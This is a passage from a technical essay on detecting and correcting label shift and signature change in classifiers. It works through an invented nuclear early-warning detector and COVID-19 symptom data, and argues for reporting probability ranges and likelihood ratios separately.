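Lipton and colleagues propose a test that uses only the detector's outputs. They prove that under BBSE's assumptions, including unchanged signatures, two sets of events produce the same distribution of outputs only if they have the same base rates. Any standard test for a difference between two samples of outputs can therefore detect label shift. Testing the outputs is also easier than testing the raw sensor data, because two-sample tests become much weaker as the number of measurements per event grows.

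They tried this on handwritten digits, with 20,000 images each for training, validation and testing. They removed some of the fives from the training and validation sets, then tested whether the classifier's outputs differed between the validation and test sets. When half the fives were missing, comparing outputs detected the shift more often than a leading method that compared the images themselves. More training of the classifier made the output comparison more sensitive.

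A warning center would need to compare the crisis stream with recent peacetime events rather than with the source data. The earlier invented detector flags 95% of attacks and 1% of harmless events. If 1% of the source data are simulated attacks, it flags 1.9% of source events but only 1% of an ordinary peacetime stream. The test would probably detect this difference within about 1,000 events, even though its only cause is the attacks that developers added to the source data. In the comparison with peacetime events, a rise in the flag rate from 1% to 3% would mean about 45 flagged events in a week instead of 15, which is far too many to blame on chance.

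The test would not show what caused the rise. Without assuming that signatures are unchanged, Lipton and colleagues can prove only that the outputs have the same distribution if nothing has changed. A different distribution therefore means that something has changed, which could be the base rates, the signatures, the sensors or the crews' rules. The test can also miss changes that cancel out, such as a fall in false alarms that offsets the alarms from real attacks.

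### Two classes and a yes-or-no output

With two classes, the share of events that the detector flags is

share flagged = attack share × detection rate + (1 − attack share) × false-positive rate

The crew observes only the left side, and all three quantities on the right may have changed. The table gives four explanations for a flag rate of 3%.

| What happened | Attack share | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
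|---|---|---|---|
| Only the base rate changed | 2.1% | 95% | 1% |
| Only the harmless signature changed | 0% | 95% | 3% |
| The base rate and the harmless signature changed | 1% | 95% | 2.1% |
| The base rate and the attack signature changed | 4% | 51% | 1% |

BBSE returns 2.1% in all four cases. More events would measure the 3% more precisely but would not help distinguish the four cases. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, which derives the same equation, says that the condition of unchanged signatures is hard to meet or verify in practice.

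A flag rate contradicts label shift only if it is below 1% or above 95%, because no attack share could produce such a rate. For example, if the detector flagged just two of 1,000 events, the false-positive rate would almost certainly have fallen, because chance alone would produce two or fewer flags only about 0.3% of the time. But the changes that matter most in a crisis add false alarms, and some attack share would exactly match any resulting flag rate between 1% and 95%.

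Assuming covariate shift instead would not help, because observable data cannot directly test that assumption either. Ulichney and Coston (2026) note this in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, which studies how to evaluate a model before using it in a new setting.

### More outputs than classes

A detector with three or more score levels gives the crew more to check. With two classes, the attack share is the only number the crew can adjust to fit the data, but three score levels have two independent frequencies, and a single attack share may not fit both.

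In this invented example, the detector scores each event low, medium or high, and a medium or high score counts as a flag. No attacks occur during the crisis, but the shares of harmless events scored medium and high both triple.

| Score | Attacks | Harmless events, peacetime | Crisis stream | Best fit under label shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 99% | 97% | 98.6% |
| Medium | 15% | 0.9% | 2.7% | 0.96% |
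| High | 80% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.45% |

The best-fitting attack share is 0.44%. At that share, about ten of 1,000 events should get medium scores, but the crew sees 27, a gap that would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times. Attacks mostly get high scores, so they can't explain a large increase in medium ones. The crew would know that a signature had changed and that the 0.44% estimate should not be trusted.

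*Quantification under prior probability shift* (2018) develops this idea for continuous scores. If label shift holds, the new scores must follow some weighted average of the two source distributions, and the test rejects label shift if no weights fit. Lipton and colleagues suggest a similar check on the sensor data themselves. The analyst reweights the source events by the estimated base rates and measures how far they still are from the new events. If label shift is a good approximation, that distance should be about the size of the sampling error.

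All of these tests miss one kind of change completely. Suppose a share c of harmless events starts to produce exactly the data that attacks produce. The harmless signature becomes

(1 − c) × old harmless signature + c × attack signature

A stream with no attacks then looks the same as one in which the old signatures hold and a share c of events are attacks. The old signatures fit perfectly, but the estimated attack share is c when the true share is zero. *Quantification under prior probability shift* also gives an example in which a weighted average fits even though the assumption of unchanged signatures is false. For a warning center, this is the worst change to miss, since the harmless events most likely to cause a false warning are the ones that look most like attacks. Measurements that the detector ignores might still distinguish these events from attacks, which is a reason to test the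 full sensor data as well as the scores.

The tests also miss small changes. In an earlier example, a rise in the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.1% was enough for BBSE to give a strong alarm a 49% posterior. If medium and high scores both become a tenth more common, the three-level test needs roughly 90,000 events for an 80% chance of detecting the change, even if the developers know the source frequencies exactly. At 6,500 events a month, collecting that many takes about 14 months.

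Splitting the classes more finely, as earlier sections recommended, weakens the test, because each extra class gives the fit another adjustable number that can hide a change in the signatures. A detector with three classes and three outputs has the same problem as the yes-or-no detector, in that a wide range of output frequencies fits perfectly. Developers who add classes would also need to add score levels or other measurements.

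The correction can still be right when the test fails. *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017) introduces a weaker assumption, which lets the signatures change as long as the ratio between them stays the same. Suppose more events of every kind happen at night during a crisis, and the share at night is the same for attacks as for harmless events. Both signatures change, so a test on data that include the time of day would reject label shift. But the likelihood ratio for any given event stays the same, so the correction formula still works.

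### The attack signature

If the crisis stream contains no attacks, its distribution is the harmless signature alone. The attack signature then has no effect on the data, so no test of the stream can reveal anything about it, however long the stream is. A goodness-of-fit test would pass with any attack signature, because an attack share of zero removes that signature from the fit.

A few real attacks would hardly change this. In the earlier example of conspicuous and faint attacks, the adversary's change of plan cut the detection rate from 96% to 58%. If one event in 1,000 were an attack, this would lower the flag rate by only 0.038 percentage points, or about one fewer flag in every 2,600 events. Distinguishing that drop from chance would take nearly 300,000 events, or almost four years at the usual rate. Even then, a fall in the number of attacks would explain the drop equally well.

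Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove a general result of this kind in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*. They construct two possible worlds that agree on all the labeled source data and on an unlimited supply of unlabeled new data, but in which one class produces different scores. Without new labels, no method can tell the two worlds apart, so a method that must work in both will list more possible classes than necessary in one of them. The result does not apply if label shift holds, but the warning center wants to check whether it does.

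### How many labels an audit needs

The alternative is to label some of the new events. Han and colleagues work out how many labels are needed to guarantee, separately for each class, that the detector's prediction sets contain the true class with a chosen probability. In their method, each event gets a score for each class, and a low score means a good match. A class goes into the set if its score is below that class's threshold, which the auditor sets from the scores of labeled new events of that class.

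With m labeled attacks, the highest threshold the data can support is the worst score among them. If the goal is to include 90% of attacks, this threshold is too low only when all m scores happen to fall within the best-matching 90%, which has probability 0.9ᵐ. In general, the smallest number of labels per class that gives any usable threshold is

m = log(δ/2K) / log(1 − α), rounded up

where K is the number of classes, α the share of each class that the sets may miss, and δ the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. For two classes, a 90% target and 95% confidence, m is 42. For a 99% target it is 437. These are minimums, and an accurate threshold takes more. Halving the error in the threshold requires about four times as many labels.

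The auditor can get 42 labeled harmless events from about five hours of the stream, if the crew can establish what each event was. For attacks, the auditor would need 42 real nuclear attacks, and as with calibration, simulated attacks can't substitute for them. With fewer than 42, the method sets no limit on the score and puts "attack" in the set for every event, which keeps the guarantee but gives the crew no information.

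An audit is more useful for rare kinds of harmless events, though the crew has to label more events as those kinds become rarer. If one type of conventional missile made up 1% of the stream, the crew would have to label about 4,200 events on average, or about 20 days' worth, to find 42 of that type.

Han and colleagues also show why each class needs its own check. In one experiment, they set a single threshold using clip art of 65 kinds of objects and tested it on photographs, aiming for sets that contained the right class 90% of the time. The sets did so 98% of the time overall, but only 19% of the time for the worst class. Classes are far more imbalanced in a warning stream, where a program that called every event harmless would be right almost every time but would miss every attack.

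### Breaking the assumption on purpose

Experimenters who have the true labels can change the signatures and measure the effect. Li and colleagues did this with five classes of artificial data, each a two-dimensional bell curve. They changed the base rates a lot, with one class rising from 10% to 37% and another falling from 35% to 1%, but changed the signatures only slightly, by increasing the variance of every class by 20%. Their prediction sets were supposed to contain the true class 90% of the time. The sets did so when the signatures were unchanged, but the figure fell to about 87% with the wider classes, even when Li and colleagues used the true base rates. The sets stayed the same size, so a user without labels would have had no sign of the problem.

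Sets based on their confidence regions, which allow for uncertainty in the estimated base rates, made the error hard to detect when there were few events. With 500 events, the sets contained the true class 91% of the time. As the number of events grew and the regions shrank, this fell to 89% with 5,000 events and 87.5% with 100,000. A wide region may therefore include the truth only because its width makes up for the error, and collecting more data removes that protection.

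Li and colleagues found a similar failure in real data when they moved from street images in Singapore to ones in Boston. Cars rose from 40% to 56% of the objects, and trailers from 0.15% to 3.8%. Correcting for the true shares still left coverage below 90%, probably because the objects looked different in the two cities.

The Amazon review experiments in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* show how the error grows with the size of the change, up to the complete switch from electronics to book reviews described earlier. The researchers trained each method on 5,000 reviews, half of them favorable, tested it on samples of 500 and varied the share of book reviews. The table gives the average error in the estimated favorable share, in percentage points, for EM and for the plain average of the classifier's probabilities.

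| Increase in the share of book reviews (percentage points) | EM, favorable share still 50% | Plain average, favorable share still 50% | EM, favorable share now 25% | Plain average, favorable share now 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 10.2 |
| 50 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 10.1 |
| 80 | 7.1 | 2.5 | 5.2 | 10.1 |
| 90 | 11.0 | 3.7 | 7.8 | 9.8 |
| 100 | 20.0 | 6.5 | 13.3 | 8.5 |

EM was more accurate when the favorable share had changed, unless the signatures had also changed almost completely. It was less accurate at every level of signature change when the share had stayed the same. The better choice therefore depends on whether the base rate has changed, which is what the user is trying to find out.

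These results are weak evidence about very rare classes. Even when signatures had not changed, EM's error was 1.5 percentage points, which is much larger than any plausible base rate of nuclear attack.

*RLSbench* covers a much wider range of changes. Its 14 datasets include tumor images from different hospitals and satellite images from different regions and years, so the signatures change in realistic ways. The researchers then altered the class shares too, and trained more than 30,000 models on 560 combinations of old and new data. When the class shares changed severely, most popular methods for adapting a classifier to new data did worse than no adaptation. Balancing the classes during training and then applying the correction formula with estimated base rates often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points.

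This is good evidence for label-shift correction in general but weaker evidence for a warning detector, because the researchers measured success by overall accuracy, which hardly depends on a class as rare as attack. They also point out that limited data makes it hard to verify that a change in signatures is small.

### COVID-19

*RLSbench* notes that COVID-19 did not fit the label-shift assumption, although disease outbreaks are the standard illustration of it. The treatments, the ages of the people infected and the virus all changed along with the share of positive tests.

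Menni, Valdes and colleagues (2022), in *Symptom prevalence, duration, and risk of hospital admission*, used reports from a British phone app to compare the symptoms of 4,990 people who tested positive for COVID-19 while the delta variant was dominant with those of 4,990 who did so under omicron, matched for age, sex and number of vaccine doses. Loss of smell fell from 52.7% to 16.7%, while sore throat rose from 60.8% to 70.5%. Of the 32 symptoms in the app, 12 became significantly less common. The change was also fast, as omicron overtook delta in Britain on December 20, 2021, less than four weeks after the World Health Organization designated it a variant of concern.

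Suppose an analyst estimated infections from reports of lost smell, using the delta figure as the detection rate and a false-positive rate of 2% (invented for this example). With 5% of people infected with delta, 4.5% would report the symptom and the estimate would be correct. If omicron then replaced delta and infections doubled to 10%, only 3.5% would report it, and the estimate would fall from 5% to 2.9% even though infections had doubled.

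Everyone in the study was vaccinated, had symptoms and had chosen to report them, so the percentages do not apply to all infections. The two periods compared also differed in season and public restrictions, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large drop in the share of participants who reported losing their sense of smell.

Treating each variant as a separate class would have restored label shift, but only once there were enough labeled omicron cases to measure the variant's symptoms. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* gives a mutation that alters a disease's symptoms as an example of a change that is essentially impossible to learn from unlabeled data. Menni and colleagues could measure omicron's symptoms because tens of thousands of app users had reported the results of swab tests, which identified infections independently of most of the symptoms. A warning center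 gets similar labels for harmless launches, since it soon learns where each missile came down, but it would have none for nuclear attacks until after the first one.

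## What can be reported when signatures may have changed

Since no test can confirm the attack signature, a warning center can either replace the label-shift assumption with a weaker one or tell the crew something less precise than a single probability. The weaker assumptions statisticians have proposed each require either attacks in the crisis stream or a judgment about what attacks would look like. The more practical option is to report a range of probabilities and show the likelihood ratio separately from the base rate. The developers can also measure in advance how the detector scores kinds of attack it was not trained on.

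### Factorizable joint shift

Label shift multiplies the frequency of each class by its own factor. Factorizable joint shift adds a second factor, which depends only on the sensor data:

q(x, y) = p(x, y) × u(x) × v(y)

The class factor v(y) can make attacks more common, and the sensor factor u(x) can make certain readings more common in every class. Suppose operators point a satellite at a war zone, and it then records events there three times as often, whatever their cause. If attacks also become more probable, the combined change involves both factors. Tasche (2026) proves in *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited* that any such change is equivalent to a label shift followed by a covariate shift.

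When the crew judges a single event, u(x) cancels because it is the same for an attack as for a harmless event. The correction formula keeps its form, with v(y) in place of the ratio of new to old base rates. But the unlabeled data alone do not determine v(y), so Tasche also requires u(x) to average 1 over each class's source signature. Then v(y) equals that ratio, and EM can estimate it.

Let c(x) be how many times more common the reading x is in the crisis stream than in the source data, and let w(y) be the current estimate of v(y). Each pass of the extended algorithm has two steps:

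c⁽ˢ⁾(x) = Σ_y w⁽ˢ⁾(y) p(y|x)

w⁽ˢ⁺¹⁾(y) = w⁽ˢ⁾(y) × Σₓ p(x|y) c(x)/c⁽ˢ⁾(x)

The first step calculates how common each reading would be if the current weights were right. The second raises the weight of a class if its typical readings are more common than calculated, and lowers it if they are rarer. With a fixed list of classes, this is the original EM algorithm in another form and gives the same base rates and posteriors. The extension also covers continuous quantities and attributes any remaining mismatch in the readings to u(x).

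That last feature can hide a mistake. In the earlier example with three score levels and no attacks, EM estimated an attack share of 0.44%, but the poor fit to the medium scores revealed that a signature had changed. The extended method gives the same wrong estimate but fits the scores perfectly, because it makes medium scores 2.8 times as common as label shift predicts and high scores a third less common. The true explanation also has the factorizable form but violates the constraint, and only labeled attacks could show that.

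A good fit is even less informative when the unknown quantity is continuous. Tasche ran the algorithm on an example in which the reading had only two possible values. From each of three starting points, the algorithm reproduced the readings almost exactly, but the resulting distributions for the unknown quantity were clearly different. A detector that estimates the size of an attack from a few alarm levels could have the same problem.

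*Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) proves that unlabeled data can determine the answer under a similar model, but the proof requires every class, including attacks, to occur in the new data.

### A new class of events

Open-set label shift keeps the signatures of the known classes fixed but allows one new class that was absent from the source data. Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022) introduced it in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*, with the example of a new disease such as COVID-19. For a warning center, the new class might be an unfamiliar missile.

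*Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows algebraically that the new class's share cannot be determined without a further assumption. For example, a stream of 97% known events and 3% new ones would produce the same data as a stream in which 51.5% of events were new and most of those looked like known events.

One way to rule this out is to assume that each known class produces some readings that no other class, including the new one, produces. PULSE, a method from Garg and colleagues, makes this assumption. It first estimates the known classes' relative shares from those readings and reweights the source data to match. It then trains a program to separate the reweighted source data from the new stream, and attributes the surplus in the new stream to the new class.

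The method needs many examples of a new class because it measures how far events resembling that class exceed their usual number. Suppose 1% of a week's 1,500 harmless events normally resemble a new missile. That is about 15 events, give or take four, so the missile would have to add about eight more to stand out. The error bound that Garg and colleagues prove is even wider, at about 18 percentage points with 95% confidence for three known classes and 1,500 new events. This figure ignores an unknown constant and the error from the source data.

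In tests on seven datasets, the new class made up between 22% and 64% of the new data, and PULSE's estimates of that share were off by an average of 0.8 to 7.8 percentage points, depending on the dataset. That could be accurate enough to track a new conventional missile that a country fires dozens of times a day, but it is useless for a single nuclear launch.

Liu and colleagues do not need distinctive readings because they assume that the log-likelihood ratio between any two classes is a linear function of chosen features. Their method also gives a confidence interval for each class's share of the stream, but it too requires the new class's share to be more than negligible.

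Chaudhari, Wald and Saria (2025) prove in *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* that if the known classes also change, the assumption behind PULSE is too weak for any algorithm to guarantee better than chance. They assume instead that the new class never produces the same readings as a known one. A new nuclear missile on a familiar type of rocket would violate that assumption. If a missile did produce unique readings, the crew would know that something was unfamiliar, but they would still have to work out whether it was an attack.

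### Several corrections for one base rate

A crew could take the base rate from analysts instead of estimating the attack share. Even then, the base rate would not determine the posterior, because many different sets of probabilities average to the same base rate. *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers* (Tasche, 2025) compares eight ways to adjust a two-class model from a base rate of 1% to one of 5%, using an invented score with 17 levels. Banks face this problem when they adjust estimates of which borrowers will default.

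Seven of the eight corrections matched the 5% target almost exactly. The label-shift formula gave an average of 6%, because the new scores did not fit any mixture of the two old signatures. The corrections gave different estimates of how well the model separated the classes. Under five of them, a random member of the positive class had about an 80% chance of outscoring a random member of the other class, the same as in the source data. Under the other three, including the label-shift formula, the chance was 93% to 95%, and the top scores received much higher probabilities. Tasche prefers corrections that keep this chance the same as in the source data, which is a reasonable precaution for a bank. A warning center could adopt the same rule but would have no attacks to check it against.

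In an invented example, analysts set the base rate of attacks at one in 1,000 events. Their detector used to flag 95% of attacks and 1% of harmless events, but it now flags 3% of all incoming events.

| Assumption | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Posterior for a flagged event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | 95% | 1% | 8.7% |
| Factorizable joint shift | 98% | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| Only the harmless signature changed | 95% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
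| Harmless signature changed and attacks became fainter | 58% | 2.9% | 1.9% |

The last three rows fit both the base rate and the flag rate. Label shift does not fit the flag rate, because under label shift the detector would flag only 1.1% of events. Factorizable joint shift fits both rates by assuming that attacks, too, have become easier to detect, but the crew has no evidence of this.

A more flexible model of change lets more answers fit the same data. *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift* (Choi, 2026) studies changes that can depend on the sensor data and the class together, and shows that different changes can produce exactly the same unlabeled data. The usual remedy is to penalize large changes, but Choi notes that a penalty "can select one solution, but cannot supply the missing information."

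Choi also tested adjusting a model's probabilities for the estimated change before building prediction ranges. In a simulation where the readings were informative about the change, this made the ranges about 30% shorter without much loss of reliability. In other simulations, the adjusted ranges missed the truth far too often. Telling the two situations apart without new labels is still an open problem.

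### Ranges in place of single numbers

If several explanations fit the data, the center can calculate the posterior under each and report the lowest and highest. Economists call this approach partial identification. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) restates its guiding principle, the economist Charles Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility": conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them become stronger. When well-supported assumptions leave a wide range, researchers should accept it. These ranges allow for changed signatures, whereas the confidence ranges of Li and colleagues cover only sampling error.

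Suppose analysts put the base rate between one in 10,000 and one in 100. The detector assigns an alarm a likelihood ratio of 891, but the developers accept that the ratio could be as low as 30 if only about one attack in 30 still resembled the simulated ones. The posterior probability of an attack then ranges from 0.3% to 90%.

| Base rate of attack | Posterior if the likelihood ratio is 30 | Posterior if the likelihood ratio is 891 |
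|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% | 8.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.9% | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 23% | 90% |

A serious objection to reporting such a range is that it includes both a probable false alarm and a probable attack, so a crew with minutes to assess an alarm can do little with it.

Reporting a single number hides the uncertainty without reducing it. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) criticizes single estimates in medicine and social science for this reason. In the example, using the midpoint of each input's range on a logarithmic scale gives a posterior of 14%. Averaging the posteriors in the four corners of the table gives 30%. If analysts considered those four combinations of inputs equally probable before the alarm, Bayes' rule gives 70%, because the alarm is evidence for the higher values. If they instead put 90% of the weight on the lower value of each input, the answer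 is 11%. A crew that saw only one of these figures would not know how much it depended on the choice of weights.

Analysts who can defend their weights should still calculate the single figure, because the range does not show which values are more probable. They should report the range beside it to show how far the figure could move if the weights were wrong.

A range can also show which further evidence would help. If radar confirms the launch with an independent likelihood ratio of 1,000, the range rises to between 75% and 99.99%. If radar should have detected a missile but did not, with a likelihood ratio of 0.05, the range falls to between 0.015% and 31%. The confirmation resolves much more of the uncertainty than the missing track does. These figures are only as reliable as the limits that the analysts and developers chose, and an attack of a kind they had not considered could fall outside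 those limits.

### Reporting the likelihood ratio separately

An officer who sees only a posterior of 47% cannot tell whether to question the sensors or the intelligence. If the display shows a likelihood ratio of 891 and a base rate of one in 1,000, the officer can question each one separately. Intelligence staff can revise the base rate without changing the detector, and engineers can lower the ratio if they learn that a radar is damaged. Separate figures also make double counting easier to notice, because the alarm itself should not raise the base rate.

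The single ratio of 891 still depends on the mix of harmless events. In the earlier three-class example, the event's data are 90 times as probable under an attack as under a harmless launch, and 8,100 times as probable under an attack as under a false track. These two ratios stay the same if harmless launches become more common. Displaying both would show the crew that the main question is whether the event is a harmless launch. The developers could split "attack" into finer classes in the same way.

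Reporting the ratio separately does not correct a wrong signature. If real attacks look different from the simulated ones, the ratio is still wrong. Users may also misread a ratio of 891 as odds of 891 to 1 that an attack is under way, so the display should show the posterior for several base rates beside the ratio.

Recent events in the crisis stream can put an upper limit on the probability of an attack without requiring an attack signature. Suppose the crew has established that recent events were harmless, and 3% of them scored at least as high as the present alarm. Even if every attack would score that high, the likelihood ratio of such a score is at most 1/0.03, or about 33. With a base rate of one in 100, the probability of an attack, given only that the score was at least this high, is at most about 25%, whatever an attack looks like. This helps with weak and moderate alarms. For the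 strongest alarms, probably no recent harmless event will have scored as high, and the data then provide no upper limit.

### Withholding attack types from training

The developers cannot test the detector on an unknown weapon, but they can test it on a known type withheld from its data. They would remove every example of one attack type, such as boost-glide missiles, from the data used to train and calibrate the detector and to estimate its error rates. After retraining, they would run the removed examples through the detector and record how many it flags, what likelihood ratios it gives them and which known class it misclassifies them as. They would repeat this for every other type.

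Closely related types have to be removed from the training data together, because a detector trained on one version of a missile may recognize another version that is supposed to be new.

The results would narrow the earlier estimate of how reassuring a silent detector is. In that example, a 20% chance of a new weapon put the likelihood ratio of silence between 0.03 and 0.23. If the detector caught between 30% and 90% of the attacks in each withheld type, the range would shrink to between 0.05 and 0.17. This assumes that a real new weapon would differ from the detector's training data no more than the withheld types do.

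A test that withholds one class from training and changes nothing else can make a method look much better than it is. Chaudhari and colleagues trained programs on photographs of indoor scenes, then added outdoor scenes as a new class, making up about 7% of the new images. The mix of indoor scenes stayed the same in one version of the test and changed in the other. The table gives each method's average precision in picking out the new class, where 1 is perfect. The domain discriminator just learns to tell old data from new. CoLOR, Chaudhari and colleagues' method, looks for a rule that flags many new images but almost none of the old ones.

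| Method | Only the new class added | Indoor scenes also changed |
|---|---|---|
| Domain discriminator | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| PULSE | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| CoLOR | 0.99 | 0.91 |

The domain discriminator was perfect until the familiar scenes changed, when it misclassified changed scenes as the new class. A crisis would also change the harmless events, so developers should combine each withheld attack type with a wartime mix of conventional launches and false tracks. They should also make the withheld type rare, because Chaudhari and colleagues found that detection became much worse as the new class became rarer.

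The test must also count errors on familiar events. In one comparison by Garg and colleagues, using photographs in 100 classes, a method recognized 99% of the new class but correctly classified only 23% of the familiar images. A detector with that fault would catch nearly every withheld attack but give the crew a very large number of false alarms.

An error in the simulator would affect the withheld types as well as the rest. For conventional missiles, the developers could run a better test, using real sensor data with known outcomes. They could train the detector only on events from before April 2024 and then test it on the recorded Iranian salvos, which included newer missiles and far more launches. This would show how often the detector mistakes an unfamiliar conventional attack for a nuclear one.
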